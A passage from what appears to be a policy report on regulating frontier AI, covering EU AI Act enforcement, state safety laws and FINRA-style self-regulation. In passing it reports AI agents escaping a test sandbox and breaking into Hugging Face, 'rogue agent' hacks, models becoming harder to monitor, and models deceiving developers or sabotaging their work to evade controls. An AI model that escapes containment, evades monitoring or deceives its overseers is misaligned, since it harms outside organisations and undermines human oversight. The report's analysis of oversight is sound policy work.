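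But the code does not give a presumption of conformity, as the EU's official toy standard does. The Act reserves that effect for harmonised standards, the official European standards that the Commission has accepted, although *Regulating AI Agents* and some other commentaries say that the code has it too. A signatory that follows the code has a good argument that it complies with the Act, but the Commission could agree that it had followed the code on every point and still find its safeguards too weak.

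Breaking a promise in the code is not in itself illegal, and the Commission can fine a signatory only for breaking the Act. In practice, a signatory that breaks the code will often break the Act too. For example, a developer that promised to test its model for biological-weapons risks and didn't would find it hard to show that it had assessed those risks some other way.

A developer that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties as one that does. It can expect more questions from the Commission and must show that its own methods are adequate, for example by comparing them with the code point by point and explaining each difference.

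### Who signed and who refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, as did the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Google signed but warned that parts of the Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe and expose trade secrets.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". It therefore has to prove in its own way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

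Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta was still the most prominent Western holdout in January 2026. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, and do not seem to have explained why.

### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The code is partly a stopgap, because the Act lets developers rely on it until a harmonised standard appears, and none has appeared for general-purpose models. The Commission requests such standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are the national standards organisations of European countries. The Commission's first AI request, in May 2023, covered only "high-risk" systems, such as software used in hiring or medical devices. The two bodies' joint committee missed its April 2025 deadline.

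The delay had several causes. The committee began before legislators had agreed on the final Act. Its members work by consensus, and many are volunteers with other jobs. They also could not simply copy international standards, because those mostly help an organisation manage its own risks, while the Act protects other people's health and rights. Since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott* (2016) that harmonised standards are part of EU law, the Commission has checked drafts more strictly.

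A standard for frontier models would be harder still, because the tests change quickly. Hassabis expects to replace benchmarks as often as every quarter, so a standard that took three years to write would be out of date before anybody could use it. It might also be no more independent than the code. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's members worked for companies or consultancies.

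Because the standards were missing, companies would have had to meet the high-risk rules without knowing exactly what they required, which was a good argument for delay. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed most of these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the package also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, effective 2 December 2026.

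The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models or the date on which the Commission could start enforcing them. The code probably helped avoid a delay, because developers could not complain that they lacked guidance on how to comply.

### What the AI Office can do

According to the European Commission, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials discuss a developer's practices and suggest improvements. If these fail, the office can use its formal powers, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as three steps of increasing severity.

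It can begin by demanding documents and information. A developer that refuses can be punished even if it has done nothing else wrong (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

If the developer's answers are not enough, or if the office suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer has to provide access, which can include the source code. A panel of outside scientists advises the office and can alert it to a dangerous model.

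The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. For instance, OpenAI could promise to let outsiders test the barriers around its hacking experiments. If the Commission accepted that promise in a formal decision, OpenAI could no longer drop it when a competitor caught up.

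The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A 5% chance of that fine would cancel the 30 million that a firm gained by cutting its testing in the earlier example of two competing developers. But a firm of this size may have much more to gain. If being first to market were worth €1 billion, even a certain fine would not deter it. Since 3% of turnover is only about eleven days of sales, the power to take a model off the market is probably the greater threat.

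The Commission's power to fine developers is slower to use than the export controls that the US Commerce Department used against Anthropic. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Before the Commission can impose a fine, the developer may see the evidence and reply in writing to the preliminary findings. The developer can later challenge the fine in court. Fable 5 was withdrawn within hours, but Anthropic had no similar chance to respond first.

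### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their rogue agents before its enforcement powers took effect, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

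Virkkunen told Euractiv that the questions covered how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. These companies had not published the summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

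The office then turned to the summer's incidents. On 9 October, its scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control. The following week, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but that officials found them insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

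On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By then the Commission had not announced a compulsory model evaluation, an order or a fine under these rules.

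The investigations could fail because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers quoted in October argued that this exemption covers both companies' incidents because they happened during tests. The exemption doesn't extend to testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, and these agents were not supposed to operate outside it.

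The Commission can reasonably answer that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk would achieve little if it began only at release, and that the Act's preamble refers to the model's entire lifecycle. OpenAI and Anthropic also accepted in the code that they should manage risks during development. But a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the Act. If a court sided with the companies, the Act would not cover some of the most dangerous work that frontier developers do, although it might still apply if the models were already on sale.

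### Too heavy or too weak

Like Meta, more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus and Mistral, found the rules too burdensome. In July 2025 they asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules would hold back European companies. The Commission refused to delay the duties on general-purpose models, and Mistral signed the code within weeks.

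The safety chapter is less burdensome than this suggests, because it applies to few companies, most of which already had safety frameworks, and it lets smaller ones comply in simpler ways. Several American states have since passed laws with similar duties, so a developer can reuse much of the work. The risk to Europe is that some companies will stay away. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation, though its dispute at the time was mainly about privacy law.

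Critics on the other side object that developers still judge themselves, since each decides which risks are acceptable. Frameworks written before the code were often vague about this. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three nonprofits and their supporters, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complained that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results, and to use all its powers if necessary, including fines and removal from the market.

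The AI Office can already demand evidence and test a model, and a developer that gives false answers risks a fine. These powers make the code considerably stronger than the voluntary American promises. But the office usually receives the model report around the time of release, so it will often discover a weak test only after the public has the model. Its evaluation unit is also small, with 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

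AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that EU officials insist the law is strong enough because they can threaten "massive fines or even bans". The Commission's record under another digital law is less impressive, since it took two years to fine Musk's social network X €120 million after opening an investigation in December 2023. President Trump has also threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, and most of the developers covered by the safety chapter are American.

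## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois each require large frontier developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, whereas the EU asked outside experts to write its code of practice. In each state, the attorney general can sue a developer that violates its framework. Most leading developers already had frameworks, so the laws mainly make voluntary commitments legally binding.

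California acted first. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and would have required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report favoured transparency, and on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a less strict bill that took effect on 1 January 2026.

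### What California requires

SB 53 covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would need almost four months to reach that total. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

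AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines the "catastrophic risk" that the law concerns as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

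A large developer's framework must explain its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside testers, the security of model weights, and the risks from models that only the developer's own staff use. The developer must review the framework every year. It can change the framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law does not make clear which version binds the developer between the change and its publication.

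When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. It may remove trade secrets and security details from published documents, but it must describe and justify the cuts and keep the originals for five years. False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless the developer made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

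Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
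- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The reports are exempt from public-records requests. The office will publish anonymised summaries every year, starting in 2027.

The whistleblower rules may be the most useful part of the law, because outsiders can rarely see whether a company follows its framework. According to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a developer may not punish or silence a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a penalty such as dismissal, the company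 must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the penalty anyway. But these rules cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trained a model above the threshold would still have to report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

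### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, copy most of California's provisions, including the thresholds and the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; final version March 2026 | July 2026 |
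| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In June 2025, New York's legislature had passed a much tougher bill that prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final act has no such prohibition. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. The amendments brought the act closer to California's law, and the only safety requirements left in it are those the developer writes for itself.

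New York has a dedicated regulator, which California lacks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, and large developers pay its costs. A developer must also file a statement of its owners and contacts with the office before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the office cannot refuse a company because its models are unsafe, as a safety licensing body could, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The act contains no whistleblower section of its own.

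Illinois is the first state to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York had dropped a similar requirement after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. The Daily Herald reported that it passed the House unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

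The audit rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are more specific than anything in the White House accord. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. For instance, if Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic, but it could audit OpenAI.

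The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and the attorney general also has a right only to a redacted copy.

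An Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework but cannot reject the framework as too weak. The company also chooses and pays its auditor. The fine may be too low to guarantee that an audit takes place. If a thorough audit cost $2 million, a company could save money by skipping the first one and paying a $1 million fine, although skipping a second could bring a $3 million fine. For a company that has publicly supported audits, the embarrassment would probably do more harm than the fine.

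### Whether the threat of fines makes promises vaguer

If a state can fine a company for breaking the company's own rules, the company has a reason to keep those rules vague. Suppose a developer releases a model before its outside testers have finished, and the maximum fine is $1 million. If its framework promised to wait for them, the attorney general might have an 80% chance of proving a violation, so the expected fine would be up to $800,000. If the framework promised only to "seek outside testing where appropriate", the chance might be 5% and the expected fine up to $50,000. The vaguer promise would reduce the expected fine by up to $750,000 for the same conduct.

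SB 53 does little to prevent this. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, without prescribing particular standards for the disclosures. New York's wording is slightly stricter, since a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. The new office could use its rulemaking power to specify how much detail is required.

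In December 2025, around the time SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Two months later it dropped the pledge to pause from the voluntary policy. If only the compliance framework counts under the law, California could not have fined Anthropic for breaking that pledge even while it was in place. A court might find that both documents count, because the law defines a framework broadly enough to include them. Still, Anthropic's example suggests that a company can keep its riskier promises out of the attorney general's reach by making them only in a voluntary policy.

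This does not show that SB 53 caused Anthropic to drop the pledge. The company gave other reasons, mainly competition and unreliable tests, and the law would have allowed the change if Anthropic published and justified it. Developers were also loosening their frameworks before SB 53 became law. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards. Zhu's finding that most framework changes weakened or removed a commitment is therefore, by itself, weak evidence about the effect of SB 53. A proper test would compare the same companies' changes before and after January 2026, and nobody seems to have published one.

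A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows more directly how a company can benefit from unclear wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had checked the Seoul pledges, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging its developer's work. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. OpenAI wrote that wording before SB 53 existed, so the law did not cause the ambiguity. But an attorney general bringing a case would have to convince a court that the company had misread its own framework.

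The fines are low, so they probably give companies only a weak reason to be vague. Larger fines would deter more violations but would also give companies more reason to be vague. The obvious solution is for the law to set minimum contents for frameworks, as the EU's code does. Developers that have signed the code's safety chapter already have less room to be vague if they use the same framework in the EU and the US.

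### Enforcement so far

California's law was the only one of the three in force in 2026. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a gap in all three state laws. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only category that might apply is deception of the developer, which would require the state to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the episode revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped. A definition that included any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems would have covered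 the break-in.

The lawsuit over the incident does not fill this gap either. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco at the end of September. The complaint, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), relies on California's computer-crime law and on a separate statute about AI and liability, also in force since January 2026. Duball, however, described the case as a class action that relies on SB 53. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, so a private group had to sue under another law.

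The liability statute bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore loses its most obvious defence, but the nonprofit still has to prove its case. The computer-crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" enters a system without permission, and OpenAI can argue that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The plaintiffs want a court order against further hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Such an order could matter more than a fine under SB 53, because a company that disobeys it risks escalating penalties for contempt.

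A $1 million fine is very small for the companies that SB 53 covers. It is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold for a large developer. OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, or $1 million roughly every 40 minutes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in more than $400 billion that year, or $1 million in less than 80 seconds. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would have come to about $390 million for OpenAI.

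The attorney general could seek several penalties at once, for example for a missing report, a misleading statement and a breach of the framework. But SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a company ignored its own testing rule for six months, a court might count one violation in total, one per model or one per day. Counting by day would make the maximum penalty around $180 million, which could change a company's decision about a release.

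### Licensed private verifiers

Another proposal would have the state license private organisations to judge whether AI systems are safe enough. It builds on the theory of regulatory markets, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) with Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. They argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves have no reason to be strict.

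Under their scheme, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve it. Every AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the target. The government supervises the regulators, checks their results and withdraws the licence of any that fail.

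California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, adapted this idea. An early version had the attorney general designate private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. To be designated, a body would submit a plan for keeping risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control acceptably low. It could then certify a developer's models, monitor them and withdraw the certificate. The attorney general could revoke the body's designation if, for instance, it lost its independence from the AI industry. Fathom, a nonprofit that supported the bill, calls such bodies independent verification organisations.

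SB 813 made certification voluntary and offered legal protection to developers who obtained it. Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, a patient dies, and the family sues the developer. Normally the family could win by proving the developer had been careless. The bill's early version gave the developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage if a licensed body had certified the model at the time. A milder design would only presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and the family could still win by proving otherwise.

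Supporters can reasonably argue that this gives a developer a much stronger incentive than a $1 million fine, since a single disaster could lead to claims worth billions. It also deals with the weakness of the Illinois audits, because the verifier applies standards that the state has approved instead of the developer's own. But if a verifier certified a dangerous model by mistake, the full defence that creates this incentive would leave an injured person with nobody to sue except perhaps the verifier, which might not have the money to pay.

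Competition between verifiers could also lower standards. Suppose one verifier takes eight weeks and rejects a third of the models it examines, while another takes two weeks and rejects almost none. If both certificates give the same legal protection, a developer racing its competitors will choose the second verifier. There are also few frontier developers, so a verifier with five clients would lose a fifth of its income by offending one.

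In theory, the state prevents this by withdrawing the licences of lenient verifiers. That works for self-driving cars, because accidents are common enough to compare, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose a strict verifier and a lenient one have five clients each, and the chance of a client causing a disaster in a given year is 1% for the strict verifier's clients and 2% for the lenient one's. Over ten years, the strict verifier's clients would cause half a disaster on average and the lenient one's would cause one, but there would still be a better than one-in-three chance that the lenient verifier's clients caused none. The state would therefore have to retest some certified models itself, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

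How the government pays verifiers matters too. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, uses a game-theory model to compare two ways of rewarding private regulators. In the first, the government rewards them only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies adjust their behaviour to how hard the regulators are looking, which leaves the regulators with little reason to invest in better methods. In the second, which the paper recommends, the government rewards regulators by default and withholds the money when it finds that they missed something they should have caught. This is a sensible way to discourage leniency, but it too depends on the government being able to find what the verifier missed.

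SB 813 stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in May 2025, and California passed SB 53 later that year. Neither SB 53 nor the New York and Illinois laws license verifiers or protect certified developers from lawsuits. A state could still combine the approaches by licensing the auditors that Illinois requires and having them check developers against minimum standards, without protecting developers from lawsuits.

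### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress could pre-empt all of these laws by passing a federal law that displaces state law on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban, and an attempt to add a similar measure to that year's defence bill also failed.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal a state law. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and no federal statute sets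 safety rules for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 as well. In September 2026 Duball reported that Congress was still at an impasse and that the president still opposed federal legislation.

The states have partly prepared for a federal law. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and California and New York can let developers follow equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents instead of the state rules. Illinois accepts federal rules in place of its whole act, but only if those rules also require independent audits at least as strict as its own.

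In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposed what it calls "reverse federalism". States would first develop similar laws, and Congress would then pass a national law that overrides state rules on the same frontier risks. OpenAI wants Congress to build on the California, New York and Illinois laws and add a formal role for CAISI. States would keep power over areas such as child protection, electricity and AI education. This is more defensible than the ban proposed in 2025, which would have blocked state laws without replacing them with anything comparable.

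A single federal law would spare developers from reporting the same incident to three states under different deadlines, and a federal agency could probably afford better experts than a state office. But pre-emption would end the state experiments that OpenAI praises. If Congress had copied SB 53 in late 2025 and overridden the states, Illinois could not have introduced its audits the following summer. Congress could avoid this by setting a minimum that states may exceed, though companies would then lose much of the uniformity they want.

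The national law might also be weaker than the state laws it replaced. OpenAI's blueprint would require companies to report critical incidents "involving deployed models", while the state laws also cover models that a company uses only internally. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and OpenAI's wording could exclude similar incidents involving unreleased models, even if Congress lowered the threshold for harm.

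## FINRA: brokers regulated by their own industry body

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the model for Hassabis's standards body. It has far more power than the planned Standards Authority would have, because federal law requires brokers to belong to it and the SEC supervises it. A firm that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public.

### The Maloney Act and the NASD

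In 1934, in response to the stock market crash of 1929, Congress created the SEC and put the stock exchanges under its supervision. But thousands of dealers traded "over the counter", meaning directly with each other and with customers, mostly by telephone. Policing them all would have required a much larger SEC.

The Maloney Act of 1938 offered a cheaper solution. Dealers could form an association that wrote rules for its members and punished breaches, provided it registered with the SEC and accepted its supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, described the government's role in self-regulation as keeping a shotgun "behind the door", loaded but ideally never used.

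Dealers did not have to join at first, but staying out was expensive. The Act let the NASD forbid its members to give non-member dealers better terms than they gave the general public. Suppose a member sold a share to the public for $50 and to fellow members for $49.50. A fellow member could resell it for $50 and keep 50 cents, but a non-member had to pay $50 and earned nothing. Competitors who agreed on such a rule by themselves would have risked an antitrust suit. The NASD had some protection because the Act overrode earlier federal laws that conflicted with it.

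From the mid-1960s the SEC directly regulated firms that had not joined the NASD, running a second system alongside the NASD's. Congress ended this arrangement in 1983 by requiring almost every firm that deals with the public to join. In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange and became FINRA.

### How FINRA makes and enforces rules

A firm that wants to trade securities for the public must register with the SEC and join a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. Its brokers must register too, and most have to pass exams. At the end of 2025, FINRA oversaw about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people with about 3,700 staff, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). A year earlier it had 4,200 staff, but many left in a voluntary buyout. FINRA spent $1.7 billion in 2025, including its subsidiaries' costs.

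FINRA must file each proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. This can take up to 240 days, though changes that FINRA classes as non-controversial can take effect immediately. The SEC can also rewrite or delete an existing FINRA rule on its own initiative.

An AI body that replaced its tests every quarter could not wait 240 days for approval of each new one, and publishing the questions for comment would spoil them. FINRA's approach to licensing exams could help with both problems. It publishes an outline of what each exam covers and keeps the questions secret from candidates, but the SEC can inspect them. An AI body could likewise have its testing procedure and thresholds approved through a public process, then change individual tests under an agency's supervision.

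In 2025, FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations of firms, which it chose by risk. It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by a specific cause, and monitored trading on 35 stock and options exchanges for signs of manipulation. FINRA cannot send anyone to prison, so it referred 1,729 cases of possible fraud, insider trading or other misconduct to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement.

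If a firm disputes a charge, a panel of three hears the case. According to FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*, a hearing officer employed by FINRA chairs the panel, and the other two members come mainly from a pool of current and former industry people who have served on FINRA committees. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which has members from inside and outside the industry. After that it can appeal to the SEC, usually within 30 days, and then to a federal appeals court.

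FINRA's annual report lists $77.6 million in fines for 2025, although its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* gives $74.2 million. FINRA also ordered firms and brokers to pay $17.1 million back to customers. It expelled only one firm and suspended four, but it barred 187 individuals and suspended 235. A barred broker cannot move to a competitor, because the competitor is also a FINRA member. The AI proposals concentrate on companies and models. A similar power to bar or suspend executives who misled a testing body might deter some misconduct that a fine would not.

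The number of cases has fallen for several years. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported a law firm's count of 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22% from the year before. The count alone does not show whether brokers behaved better or FINRA became more lenient.

Most of FINRA's revenue comes from regulatory fees, which depend on factors such as a firm's income, its staff and the volume of trading. A firm therefore cannot cut its bill by complaining about an examiner. FINRA keeps fines separate from its operating budget and does not count them when it sets employees' pay. In its budget for this year, FINRA (2026) says that it could meet its goals without imposing any fines. This removes the incentive to fine firms to raise money. In 2025 it gave its members $150 million in rebates, roughly twice what it collected in fines, because it had more money than it needed.

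Public governors must hold a majority on FINRA's board. This requirement dates back to reforms that followed a scandal in the 1990s, when dealers had far too much influence over the NASD. Members elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a medium-sized firm and three from large firms. Small AI developers would probably want a similar guarantee of seats.

### The price-quoting scandal of the 1990s

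In the 1990s the NASD both regulated dealers and owned Nasdaq, the electronic market on which many of them traded. Several dealers competed in each share, each quoting a price at which it would buy and a higher price at which it would sell. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, called the spread, was a cost to investors and a source of profit for dealers. Most shares traded in eighths of a dollar, so the smallest normal spread was 12.5 cents.

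In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz compared 1991 quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares with those for 100 similar shares on the New York and American stock exchanges. Quotes on the exchanges used all eighths of a dollar, but Nasdaq dealers hardly ever used odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜, for 70 of the 100 shares, including Apple's. If no dealer quotes an odd eighth, the spread cannot fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes would then lose at least $250 to the spread, when competition might have cut the loss to $125.

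Trading volume and the other usual explanations for wide spreads did not account for the pattern. Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding, but price data alone could not prove it, and other economists argued that traders might naturally prefer round numbers. The round-number explanation became harder to believe in late May 1994, when newspapers reported the findings and dealers in several large companies' shares, including Microsoft's, immediately began using odd eighths. The spreads on those shares fell by almost half.

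The Justice Department and the SEC investigated. In August 1996 the SEC reported that many dealers had followed a shared pricing convention and had harassed or refused to trade with others who broke it. The NASD had seen signs of the convention since about 1990 but had not acted properly on them. It had also been lax with dealers who failed to honour their quotes or reported trades late, while pursuing small trading firms that the dealers disliked. The SEC concluded that the dealers had gained undue influence over their own regulator.

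The SEC censured the NASD and made it promise to spend an extra $100 million on surveillance, examinations and enforcement over five years. At least half the seats on its governing board had to go to people from outside the industry. Professional hearing officers would preside over disciplinary cases, and staff would decide what to investigate without the dealers' approval. The NASD had already begun to separate its regulatory work from Nasdaq on the advice of a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman. It sold its stake in Nasdaq between 2000 and 2006, and most of FINRA's $2.3 billion reserve originally came from that sale.

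The dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' antitrust claims, which equals about thirteen years of FINRA fines at the 2025 rate. Private lawsuits may therefore have cost them more than their regulator's penalties did.

The scandal is a serious warning about the FINRA model, since the SEC had supervised the NASD throughout and could have stepped in at any time. Two academics uncovered the pattern because outsiders could study the quotes. Outsiders could not study secret tests of AI models in the same way, so a frontier AI body would have to publish enough about its decisions, such as how often each founder's models passed and what exceptions it granted, for outsiders to notice favouritism.

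### The attempt to expel Alpine Securities

A long-running case against Alpine Securities, a Salt Lake City brokerage, shows how FINRA's heaviest penalty works in practice. FINRA's complaint, filed in July 2019, mainly charged that Alpine had taken customers' money and securities and misused their assets, according to FINRA's *Alpine Securities Decision* (2022). Among other things, the firm had introduced a $5,000 monthly account fee. FINRA accuses Alpine of stealing more than $54 million in total, according to InvestmentNews' *Supreme Court slaps down brokerage's appeal vs. FINRA expulsion case*.

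In March 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine's expulsion and told the firm to pay customers more than $2.3 million and stop the misconduct. Alpine's appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council kept the expulsion on hold. That October Alpine sued FINRA, arguing that the organisation's powers were unconstitutional.

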